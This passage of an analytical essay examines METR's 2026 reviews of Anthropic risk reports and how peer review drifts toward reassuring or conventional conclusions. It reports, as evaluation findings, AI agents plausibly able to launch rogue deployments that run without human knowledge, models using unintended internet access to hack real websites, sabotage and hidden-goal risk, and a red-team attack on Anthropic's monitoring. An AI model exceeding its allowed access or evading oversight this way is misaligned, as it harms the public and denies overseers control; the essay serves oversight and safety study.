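Anthropic did not use the veto. METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Opus 4.6 differed from Opus 4.5 in size and training, and it says none of its major conclusions depended on the missing details. METR could also say publicly, throughout the process, that it was reviewing the report. If Anthropic had blocked the review, METR could not have published its reasons, but people who knew a review was under way could have asked what had happened to it.

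## Did later evidence bear out the conclusions that reviewers endorsed?

By March 2026, METR had twice agreed with Anthropic that the company's models posed a very low risk of sabotage. METR published further reviews of Anthropic's conclusions in May and October. It also completed two assessments of its own, for which it collected evidence inside AI companies instead of critiquing a company's draft.

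A conclusion that reviewers endorsed can become outdated without having been wrong when it was published. Suppose a company writes in February that its best model cannot do a researcher's job, and by August it has a newer model that can. The February statement no longer describes the company's best model, but it was wrong only if the February model could already do the job.

### A survey of 16 employees

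Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) covers the danger that AI will automate scientific research, including AI research. Each new model could then help to build the next one sooner, leaving people less time to check that it was safe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily replace even an entry-level researcher at the company. It concluded that this model and any weaker one posed a very low risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research.

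Opus 4.6 already did too well on most of Anthropic's tests of independent work for them to show its limits, so the company relied mainly on its survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, lists many objections to that survey.

The most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". An employee who put the chance at 1% and one who put it at 45% would both have chosen it, but only the 1% estimate supports a claim of very low risk. METR suggested adding an option for chances below 1% or letting people write in any percentage.

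METR also thought the survey's wording might push employees toward reassuring answers. Anthropic told them at the top of the form that it would use the survey to help decide whether the model had reached ASL-4, a level that calls for stronger safeguards. It put the key question in a table about abilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months.

Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic messaged those five and then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw only summaries of these exchanges and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But questioning only the people who gave alarming answers can bias a survey even without any pressure. If misreading the question led two people to overrate the model and two others to underrate it, the follow-up would correct only the overestimates.

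METR had another reason to distrust such answers. In its 2025 trial, described in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced software developers did 246 tasks, some with AI tools and some without. Afterwards they estimated that the tools had cut their working time by 20%, but the tools had increased it by 19%. METR (2026) has since found that newer models do speed developers up. It also warns that this kind of trial has become unreliable, because some developers decline to take part or keep some of their work out of it.

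The trial gives METR's objection only limited support. It is a good reason to distrust the survey's precision, but it does not show that the survey understated the danger. The developers in the trial overrated the AI, and if Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, Opus 4.6 was even less capable than they thought.

A different objection mattered more by the end of the year. Anthropic had asked whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate research, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically well before that. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, the company could move much faster than before, so the danger could exist even if the model could not fully automate research.

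### Agreeing on other grounds

As in March, METR endorsed Anthropic's conclusion but not its argument. It agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had had only the evidence in the original report. It was persuaded by its own testing of the model and by months of public use without any credible report of Opus 4.6 automating a dangerous field of science. Anthropic had privately shared more evidence, such as examples of the model's mistakes, which METR found useful but not sufficient. Without its own testing and the record of public use, METR would have asked for much more information and might have rated some of the issues as critical.

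METR wrote two versions of the review and sent both to Anthropic on 27 April. The original covers the report as it then stood, and the updated version covers the report as METR expected Anthropic to revise it. In summarising the survey, Anthropic had counted one of the five employees among those who thought the model fell short, although that person had never directly answered the key question, even after the follow-up. METR called this a significant issue in the original review but removed it from the updated version, where it reports no problems with how Anthropic presented the evidence.

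METR advises readers to start with the original, as it did in March. Someone who read only the update and the unrevised public report would be told that Anthropic had presented its evidence fairly, even though that report still counted a missing answer as a "no". The correction improved one sentence, but a survey of 16 people remained the main evidence.

Nothing published since suggests that Opus 4.6 could automate research, so METR's conclusion has held up and is probably correct. But it did not apply to Claude Mythos Preview, a much more capable model. Anthropic had published a separate risk update for Mythos Preview on 7 April, a month before METR's review came out in May, so it had already surpassed the model that METR reviewed. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reprints a later reply in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company first had models of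 Mythos Preview's class in February.

### Why Anthropic raised its rating in August

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August 2026, covering evidence up to 15 July. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". This is the risk that a model causes catastrophic harm by acting on aims its developers did not intend.

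thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, goes through the argument claim by claim. Anthropic divides the risk into three parts: misalignment it already knows about, unknown misalignment that affects a model's behaviour broadly, and unknown misalignment that appears only in certain situations. The total is

R = Σ pᵢ × hᵢ × uᵢ,

where pᵢ is the probability that misalignment of type i exists, hᵢ is the harm to expect if it does, and uᵢ is the share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent.

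The formula is true by definition, as thezvi points out, so the conclusion depends on the sizes of the factors. Anthropic's estimates of them rely heavily on the claim that its models probably lack strong "covert capabilities" and so could not do serious harm without leaving traces. Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did.

Treating failures as unrelated can greatly understate the expected harm. In a hypothetical case where hidden misalignment has a 1% chance of existing and safeguards would miss 5% of the harm, the expected harm is 0.05% of the full amount. But if there is a 10% chance that the model can act covertly after all, and in that case hidden misalignment is 20% likely and safeguards would miss 80% of the harm, the expected harm rises to about 1.6% of the full amount, more than 30 times as much. The reviewers of the Kansas laboratory had also objected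 to treating failures as unrelated.

Anthropic thought its claims supported a rating of "very low", but it chose "low" as a precaution because its uncertainty had grown. The change therefore mostly reflected lower stated confidence, and thezvi thought it was justified. The new rating also covered stronger models. One of them, an internal model Anthropic calls Model 2, scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview. The new rating is therefore poor evidence that METR was wrong in March to accept "very low" for Opus 4.6.

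Other findings are harder to attribute to newer models. Anthropic had argued, in part, that its monitoring would have revealed widespread misbehaviour. In reply, thezvi points to an evaluation in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed this only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of biological weapons risk is the plainest case of an assessment that was wrong when it was made. Anthropic uses automatic filters to stop its models from helping anyone make such weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were not running on contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. When Anthropic made its February assessment, it did not know about this gap, which was already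 nine months old. It later retroactively worsened its rating for known types of chemical and biological weapons, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

METR had not reviewed the February report's sections on these weapons, so it did not endorse this mistake. As with the mistake about Opus 4's training, careful reading alone would probably not have found the gap. A reviewer would have needed to ask for proof that the filters were running on every route people could use to reach the models.

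### An endorsement that depends on weak models

METR's *Updates* dates its review of the August report's misalignment section to 20 October 2026. METR's best guess was that the risk had indeed been low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and to the models' training to behave well. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk, so its agreement is limited evidence that the risk was low.

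An endorsement based on a model's limited ability also lasts only until models improve, whereas one based on good safeguards might carry over to the next model. METR gave its verdict fourteen weeks after the date the August report covered. By the end of October, Anthropic had finished training two more internal models, Model 3 and Model 4, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR may have been right about July, but its review did not cover those two models.

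METR had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR had considered the cuts in the 2025 pilot reasonable, but this time the cuts made Anthropic look better on an important point. Outsiders know this only because METR read the uncut text and was able to say that the missing examples were unfavorable.

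### Four companies and a way out

METR chose the question for the first of its own assessments, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. METR asked whether the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally could start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without any human's knowledge or permission, and how hard such a deployment would be to shut down.

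Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited written reasoning, along with private information about how it used and monitored the models. METR also ran its own tests and drew on a three-week exercise in which one of its staff attacked part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses.

METR concluded that agents in February and March plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them very hard to stop. It expected agents to become considerably better at this within months.

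That finding is compatible with METR's agreement, in the same period, that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, though it sounds more worrying. A small rogue deployment that staff soon discover and shut down is far less serious than a catastrophe, and the companies' best internal models were probably stronger than Opus 4.6. METR assessed the chance of catastrophe when it answered Anthropic's question, and described what could already go wrong when it answered its own.

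The companies had no right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before publication, as a notice, and made small edits for accuracy or to add information. This was more freedom than it had had in its reviews of Anthropic's reports, where Anthropic could veto publication. The companies still had considerable influence:

- Any company could leave without public notice at any point before it approved the use of its private information.
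- Companies could remove or anonymise private information about themselves, and METR mentioned this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions.
- METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant.
- METR tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

METR disclosed all of this itself and stands by its conclusions. The term allowing companies to withdraw silently is the biggest problem for generalising from the results. If a fifth company had joined, disliked its private report and left, the published text could look the same. There is no sign that this happened, but readers cannot rule it out. The limited comparison between companies is also a problem, because an average finding for four companies can hide one with much weaker monitoring than the others.

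### Twice as fast as what?

In its second assessment, METR returned to the possibility it had raised in May that AI could speed up research without fully automating it. METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes much of it. Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with important staff. In a few cases it withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

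METR relied partly on an index that Anthropic uses to combine many benchmark scores into one number. Since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on all the evidence, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. With considerable uncertainty, it attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* adds that METR did not think AI could yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training entirely by itself.

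Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that the index may exaggerate real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. METR also cautions that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. On the other hand, it says progress could speed up further as AI takes over more research tasks.

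In August, Anthropic wrote that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, sets this beside METR's estimate of "about twice". The two use different baselines, so they don't necessarily contradict each other. METR compared Anthropic's pace with its earlier pace, while Anthropic compared it with the pace it would have without AI.

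If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, as in METR's figures, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. The speed-up from AI is therefore 2 divided by 1.2, or about 1.7.

| Pace compared with March 2024 to October 2025 | Pace without AI, if AI causes 80% of the increase | Speed-up from AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.06 | 1.2 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 2.1 |

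This calculation is rough because the 80% is a guess and researchers already had some help from AI before October 2025, which would raise the figures in the last column. Still, METR's central estimates fit Anthropic's August statement better than the headlines suggested. The statement could have been true in July but out of date by October, since Anthropic finished two new models in between.

Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold for dramatic acceleration depends on which comparison the threshold uses. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point where AI speeds up research enough to produce two years of progress in one. Based on the study and Anthropic's policy, Ajeya Cotra of METR thought the company appeared to have crossed it already.

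Anthropic's own published estimates had been rising too. According to thezvi, the company put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more in September's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, and at about 1.7 times in the later card for Haiku 5.5. METR used Anthropic's index but reached a slightly higher figure, 1.9, because it could publish a number based on newer data, which included models that Anthropic had not released. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

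### What METR had expected

The result surprised METR more than it surprised Anthropic. According to thezvi, METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. In May, Todd had looked at public data in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* and judged it too early to tell.

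METR's staff were also sceptical about their own gains. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, technical workers typically said that AI had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's employees gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they remembered the 2025 trial.

At least one person at METR disagreed with the prevailing view. Kwa (2026) argued in July that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa relied on Anthropic's statement that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024, and assumed that the new code was as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR rejected the assumptions or the conclusion. Even if Kwa was right, the pace of progress would not necessarily have doubled, because experiments also need computing power and time to run.

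Reviewers who share a field's beliefs may find what they expect. METR moved away from its earlier position because of its study, so that is less likely here. METR also gave little weight to its most dramatic evidence, informal polls in which employees using the best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI.

### Do outsiders reach different answers?

METR reviewed Anthropic's reports four times between October 2025 and October 2026 and agreed with the main conclusion each time. When it gathered the evidence itself, it reported that small rogue deployments were plausible and that progress had roughly doubled. One could infer that outsiders are more critical when they don't work from a company's draft.

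The record does not support such a strong claim. METR's own assessments covered different questions, later dates and stronger models than its reviews did, and neither overturned a conclusion METR had endorsed. The acceleration study's result was close to what Anthropic's staff already thought. Nobody has yet had one group of outsiders review a company's draft while another answered the same question from the raw data.

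The differences so far are in what METR could notice. Anthropic's February argument focused on full automation, and METR could only object that this left out partial automation. Once METR had the internal data, it could estimate the size of the omitted effect. Its staff also found new weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring by attacking it. Direct access also made METR less certain about some things. It changed its view of what might slow progress several times as Anthropic supplied more detail, and it reported little confidence in its finding that nothing important would slow it in the next year.

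### The evidence that Anthropic removed

METR gave Anthropic a full report of about 100 pages on the acceleration study. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Rodriguez notes that the cuts included most of the reasoning behind the 80% estimate. METR's findings depended on the missing material. METR could say so, and it could also publish its overall conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions.

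METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Doing so is harder than usual in this case because researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret the evidence. Another expert who saw the same data might have estimated 1.4 or 2.5.

McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worried METR. He called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still weighing.

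The argument for withholding evidence is good when the evidence describes how Anthropic achieved its gains. It is weaker when the evidence only shows how large the gains were, and readers cannot tell how much of the missing material was of each kind. The argument also doesn't require withholding the evidence from everyone outside the company except METR. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and thezvi agreed that Congress should ask for the full report. A second group of experts could then check METR's estimate without publishing anything a competitor could use.

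## What pushes reviewed reports toward conventional or reassuring conclusions?

When Anthropic cut evidence from METR's acceleration study, METR could tell readers about the cuts. Other influences on a reviewed report are harder to see because nothing is deleted. One is conformity pressure, which moves a judgement toward what others expect, believe or prefer, regardless of the evidence. It can come from the company, fellow reviewers or the reviewer's own field, and it sometimes pushes toward alarm.

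### Starting from the draft

A draft risk report already includes a conclusion about how dangerous the model is. The reviewer looks for flaws in that conclusion and accepts it unless one is decisive. Someone who would have put a risk at 10% after reading the raw results might instead read a competent argument for 1%, find several gaps, decide that none is serious enough to reject the argument, and accept a rating of "low".

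Part of the push comes from anchoring, the tendency of a first number or opinion to pull later judgements toward it. *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions* (Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which even a clearly irrelevant starting signal influenced people's decisions. The rest comes from the burden of proof, which falls on whoever wants to change the draft. If the evidence is too thin to settle a dispute, the draft stands, and evidence about catastrophic risk is usually thin.

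Vague wording makes agreement even easier. Anthropic called the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 "very low but not negligible", and METR agreed in the same words without giving a number. A reviewer who thought the risk was one in 200 and another who thought it was one in 10,000 could both have agreed with that description.

### Asking more proof of unwelcome results

Mahoney (1977), in *Publication Prejudices*, tested whether reviewers judge a method by its results. He sent 75 reviewers for a behaviourist psychology journal a made-up manuscript about an experiment on whether children lose interest in an activity once adults stop rewarding them for it. Behaviourists recommended such rewards and mostly denied that the rewards had this effect. Every reviewer received the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney varied the results and, when the results were mixed, their interpretation. He received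 67 reviews and converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 6.

| Version of the manuscript | Rating of the method | Recommendation to publish | Reviewers who noticed an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welcome results | 4.2 | 3.2 | 25% |
| Unwelcome results | 2.4 | 1.8 | 71% |
| No results shown | 3.4 | 3.4 | 36% |
| Mixed results, welcome interpretation | 2.5 | 0.5 | 54% |
| Mixed results, unwelcome interpretation | 2.7 | 1.4 | 29% |

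The error in the last column was a real mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. The text described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, and the results covered 12 children. Reviewers who disliked the results were almost three times as likely to notice it. But the groups of reviewers were tiny. The percentages in the first two rows represent 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14.

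Emerson and colleagues (2010) found something similar in a larger trial at two orthopaedic journals. They wrote two versions of a paper comparing antibiotic treatments and planted the same errors in both. The versions were identical except that the first reported that one treatment worked better and the second reported no difference. At one journal, 98% of reviewers recommended publishing the first version and 71% recommended publishing the second, as Raloff reported in *Science News*. The gap at the other journal was not statistically significant. Across both journals, reviewers found an average of 0.41 planted errors in the first version and 0.85 in the second.

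Other studies suggest that the effect on publication is often small. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* followed manuscripts submitted to the medical journal *JAMA*. After adjusting for quality, it found that the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.87 to 1.96, so there may have been no preference. Discover Magazine describes an experiment in which 127 reviewers scored a conference abstract about one point higher, out of ten, when its result was statistically significant. The researchers doubted that this would change many decisions.

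For risk reports, the difference in how hard reviewers look for errors matters more than whether they like the paper. A set of assessments might contain 100 mistakes that exaggerate the danger and 100 that understate it. Reviewers who expect low risk would find the alarming results unwelcome. At Mahoney's rates, they would catch 71 of the exaggerations and 25 of the understatements, leaving 29 and 75. Every correction would be right, and the total number of mistakes would fall from 200 to 104, but the assessments, which had been balanced, would now lean toward reassurance.

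One protection is to ask reviewers to look for both overestimates and underestimates of a model's capabilities. METR looked for both in its gpt-oss review, where one of its requests led to lower scores and others could have raised them.

### The five employees who changed their answers

Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6 shows how hard it can be to tell a correction from conformity. Of the 16 employees asked whether the model could soon replace an entry-level researcher, three said this was likely and two said it was already possible. After Anthropic followed up with those five, its risk report stated that 0 of 16 believed it.

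METR wrote in March that this phrasing "somewhat overstates the results". It said then that all five had changed to negative answers only after the follow-up, which might have pressured them. (METR later established that one of the five had never directly answered the key question.) METR said it was very uncertain how much the pressure mattered and classed the issue as minor.

The change in answers may have an innocent explanation. "Entry-level researcher" could mean someone who carries out well-defined coding tasks, or someone who takes a vague idea and works on it for weeks. An employee with the easier job in mind might reasonably have switched from yes to no after learning what the question meant. Nothing published since suggests that Opus 4.6 could do the harder job, so the final count was probably more accurate than the first.

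People could have felt pressure to change their answers even if nobody behaved badly. Anthropic wrote only to those who had given alarming answers, and someone asked to explain an answer can tell that it stands out. It is easier to change the answer in one line than to defend it in what may be a long argument with colleagues who have seen more of the evidence.

Because Anthropic did not go back to the other 11, any mistaken noes stayed in the count. Suppose four of the 16 believed that the model could do the job, and each employee had a 20% chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, 5.6 people would say yes: 3.2 who meant it and 2.4 who did not. A follow-up that cleared up every misunderstanding among the yeses, without any pressure, would leave an average of 3.2, somewhat below the true four. It would leave zero only if all four believers had misread the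 question, which has a chance of about 0.16%. A count of zero is therefore good evidence that few or none of the 16 believed it if the follow-up was neutral, but much weaker evidence otherwise. Whether it was neutral cannot be determined from the published figures.

Even a reliable result of zero out of 16 would be imprecise. If the 16 people were a random sample of a large staff, the result would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with up to 17% of the staff thinking the model could do the job.

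Anthropic could have reduced the doubt with little effort by having someone with no part in the safety decision ask all 16 respondents to explain their answers. It could also have written "five of 16 at first, none after follow-up" in the risk report. It had already published the first answers in the model's system card.

### Narrower claims and wording that everyone can sign

A reviewer may point out that a company's evidence does not cover some danger. The company can then gather the evidence, which might take months, or quickly add a statement that the report does not address that danger. The narrower claim is more accurate, but people who read only that the risk is "low" may not notice that the claim now covers less.

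METR raised a problem of this kind in its February review. Anthropic had argued that people would probably notice if information that made models misbehave spread to hundreds of copies of Opus 4.6. METR agreed about use inside Anthropic, but not about use by customers. Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal use, and METR objected that this "assumed away" the possibility of trouble starting outside the company and then spreading inside. METR withdrew the objection in March, after Anthropic revised the report, but did not explain how the revision answered it.

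Reviewers can also settle a disagreement by choosing words vague enough for all of them to accept. Five reviewers might put the chance of a serious incident at 1%, 1%, 2%, 10% and 30%, yet all could probably accept "low, with considerable uncertainty". The middle estimate is 2%, but the average is 8.8%, more than four times as high. If the five are equally credible and the decision depends on expected harm, the average is the better guide, but the agreed wording obscures the two high estimates that account for most of it.

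Those two may accept the sentence without anyone having to suppress them, because "considerable uncertainty" seems to include their view, while the other three accept the sentence because it says "low".

### Following the other reviewers

Reviewers move their scores toward those of other reviewers. For *Social Influence among Experts*, Teplitskiy, Ranu and colleagues recruited 277 faculty members at seven American medical schools to review 47 research proposals. After scoring a proposal, most reviewers saw scores that the researchers had invented and attributed to other reviewers. These reviewers changed their own scores 47% of the time. Those who had given very good scores lowered them 64% of the time, while those who had given very bad scores raised them only 24% of the time. Very highly cited researchers changed their scores 24% less than others, so a panel's scores may drift toward those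 of its most eminent member.

The fake scores contained no information about the proposals, but the reviewers didn't know that, and giving some weight to a colleague's opinion is normally sensible. *Prior and Prejudice* (2020) adds that grant panels usually aim for consensus. A reviewer may therefore change a score to be consistent with the others without changing their mind.

*Conservatism Gets Funded?* (Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2021) combined that experiment with a second one, for a total of 369 reviewers and 97 proposals. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, and those who saw higher scores raised theirs by 0.45. Nobody changed their scores in a small control group whose members saw only their own scores again.

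Lane and colleagues conclude that criticism influences reviewers more than praise does, but this is less certain than the finding that reviewers are influenced at all. Reviewers with middling scores allow the fairest comparison, because only they could have received either higher or lower fake scores. In the simplest analysis of that group, the changes were nearly symmetrical, at 0.63 points down and 0.56 up. The gap was wider (0.91 down and 0.51 up) when the researchers compared responses from the same reviewer.

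The reviewers' comments suggest that after seeing lower scores, they often went back to the proposal and found more weaknesses. This hurts a grant proposal, but the effect on a risk report depends on what the draft argues. Finding more weaknesses in a case for safety makes the model look more dangerous, while finding more in a warning makes the model look safer. This habit would make bold claims of both kinds less likely to survive, so a report could become more conventional without becoming more reassuring.

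Stelmakh and colleagues found no evidence that reviewers follow whoever speaks first. At ICML 2020, a large machine learning conference, they asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion of 755 papers and the least favourable to open it for another 789. If reviewers followed the first speaker, the conference should have accepted a larger share of the first group. It accepted 21% of the first group and 25% of the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. All the reviewers had submitted their own reviews before the discussion began, which may have made the first speaker less influential.

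However, the spread of the reviewers' scores on each paper fell by about a fifth, while the average score barely moved. Anyone who saw only the final scores would have overestimated how much the reviewers initially agreed.

Reviewers can agree without having found the right answer. Stelmakh and colleagues describe a study by Hofer and colleagues (2000) in which pairs of reviewers judged the quality of medical care. Discussion increased agreement within each pair but not between pairs. If discussion had moved each pair closer to the truth, it should also have moved the pairs closer to one another.

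### Do climate assessments understate the danger?

Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues (2013), in *Climate change prediction*, argue that climate scientists err "on the side of least drama". In their view, scientists value restraint and therefore demand more evidence for a dramatic conclusion than for a mild one. They also suggest that scientists may hold back for fear of being accused of exaggeration. Critics have often accused the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, of alarmism.

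Some of the IPCC's climate projections have been too low. In 2001 it predicted that the sea would rise by less than 2 millimetres a year, but from 1993 to 2006 it rose by 3.3 millimetres a year. Arctic summer sea ice also shrank much faster than the models had projected. The IPCC's projections left out the greenhouse gases that melting permafrost could release, although permafrost holds more than twice as much carbon as the atmosphere. Leaving out an uncertain effect treats it as zero, and an AI company does the same if it omits a threat from its risk estimate because nobody has a good test for it.

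Some evidence in the same paper points the other way. The IPCC's first report predicted more warming and sea-level rise than occurred, and its next three temperature predictions were about right overall. The IPCC's statements on hurricanes were slightly more forceful than those of a later group of ten experts with a wide range of views. Brysse and colleagues also accept that predictions can be too low for reasons unrelated to scientists' restraint, such as sudden changes in the climate that models are slow to capture.

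A newer study suggests that agreeing on a text does not always make it milder. The IPCC's lead authors and member governments together produce a summary for policymakers from a longer technical summary. Galiani, Mettola La Giglia and Sosa (2026), in *Divergence in Climate Change Communication*, used AI language models to score about 114,000 matched pairs of claims from six rounds of IPCC reports and from newspapers. The summaries for policymakers stayed within the reported ranges but leaned toward the more severe end of the technical evidence, mainly by emphasising the larger effects. Pielke, in *Does the IPCC Exaggerate Climate Science?*, notes that scores from three different language models showed a shift in the same direction.

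Both findings can be right, because Brysse and colleagues compared predictions with outcomes, while Galiani and colleagues compared summaries with the technical reports behind them. Suppose a technical report gives a range of 2 to 4 for some effect, and the true value turns out to be 5. A summary that emphasizes 4 is more alarming than the report but still understates the danger.

Governments may also influence the wording in different directions. In *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports*, Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue that a text can become biased when its authors share a nationality with governments that comment on the draft.

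According to the fact-checking site Gigafact (2025), the IPCC's mid-range forecasts have been very accurate, but its reports have often understated high-end risks. Gigafact suggests that requiring several lines of evidence and approval by nearly 200 governments filters out worst cases that are possible but less certain. If that is correct, reviews of AI risk could have the same problem, because they mostly concern high-end risks. But the IPCC's experience does not show that requiring many people to agree always makes a risk report too mild.

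### Reviewers who expect danger

Many of the people who know how to test AI models for catastrophic risks took up the work because they were worried about those risks, and that worry may influence how they judge the evidence. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) makes a partisan version of this complaint, pointing to links between METR and effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible. It also notes that METR grew out of a research centre led by Paul Christiano, who had worked with Anthropic's chief executive at OpenAI.

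The article lists connections but identifies no finding that METR got wrong because of them. The connections could also bias METR in opposite directions, since shared worries about AI might make it too alarmed and old friendships might make it too lenient toward Anthropic.

The broader concern is still reasonable, and Mahoney's experiment supports it. His reviewers favoured what their own field believed, whether or not it was reassuring. Reviewers who expect AI to be dangerous might examine a low test score closely and accept a high one with little checking, so the mistakes left in the report would mostly exaggerate the danger. Fear of blame pushes reviewers in the same direction, because a reviewer who endorses a model that later causes a disaster will always be remembered for it, while hardly anyone will remember a reviewer who asked for an unnecessary test.

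METR's record gives little sign that it leans strongly toward alarm. It agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion four times, and its own study found that AI was speeding up research more than its staff had expected. Still, almost all the extra work it recommended in the Opus 4.6 review would test the case for safety more rigorously. That is natural when reviewing a case for safety, but the review therefore isn't evidence of how METR would treat an exaggerated warning.

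Researchers could test this directly by adapting Mahoney's design. They would send reviewers the same description of a biology test, with a high model score in half the copies and a low score in the other half, and ask how good the test was. Reviewers who found more faults when the score was low would be leaning toward alarm, and those who found more when it was high would be leaning toward reassurance. The experiment would need no confidential data. Including reviewers who doubt that AI poses catastrophic risks would also show whether a mixed panel catches errors that METR and similar groups miss.

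### Removing hazardous detail is different

Removing dangerous information can also make a report blander. For example, a company might replace an exact account of how a model helped a tester past a difficult step in growing a virus with the statement that the model "gave useful help with a difficult step". The company's view of the danger has not changed. If it also changed "useful" to "limited", it would need a reason other than withholding dangerous information.

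For the Opus 4.6 report, METR checked what kind of material Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the cuts balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any missing passage mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. Anthropic had labelled four of the five cuts as protecting intellectual property and one as protecting public safety. METR found that one of the four contained no intellectual property, though it was commercially sensitive. It thought that publishing the five passages would not have helped the public much, but that Anthropic could have released some information from one of them with little downside.

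Readers can't tell cuts made for safety from cuts that make the company look better unless a reviewer has read the report both before and after the cuts. Some of Anthropic's cuts to its August report made the company look better.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

The best-supported remedy is for reviewers to record a judgement before they see the developer's conclusion or each other's views. Mahoney suggested that reviewers assess a method without seeing its results. In his experiment, reviewers who saw no results rated the method lower than those who saw welcome results and higher than those who saw unwelcome ones, which is consistent with results distorting judgement in both directions. But across all the groups, agreement on the quality of the method was close to chance, although the reviewers had predicted that they would agree strongly. A company would therefore need several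 independent judgements and should expect them to differ.

Reviewers apparently did not cling to their first scores in one trial of peer review, though the trial could have missed a small effect. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in Peer Review* (Conitzer, 2023) reports that some reviewers scored a flawed version of a paper and then revised their scores for a corrected version, while others saw only the corrected one. On one measure, a score from the second group beat a score from the first about 64% of the time before the revision and 49% after it. Ties counted as half, so 50% would mean no difference.

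Less evidence supports publishing the first review, but METR's practice shows how it helps readers. METR described its changes between February and March as "mostly subtractive" and listed the removed objections in an appendix to the March review. Without that list or the February review, readers would have seen only the milder version and would not have known which objections METR had removed. There is no good evidence yet on whether publishing the first review makes the developer's report more accurate. Doing so might also make reviewers reluctant to withdraw an objection that turns out to be wrong.

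Recording dissent preserves disagreement that discussion tends to hide. In the example with five reviewers, "estimates ranged from 1% to 30%" is far more informative than "low, with considerable uncertainty". But one badly informed reviewer can make the range look alarming, so each outlying estimate needs a published reason. METR's separate verdicts on each claim have a similar benefit. METR could agree with Anthropic overall while stating that it was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals.

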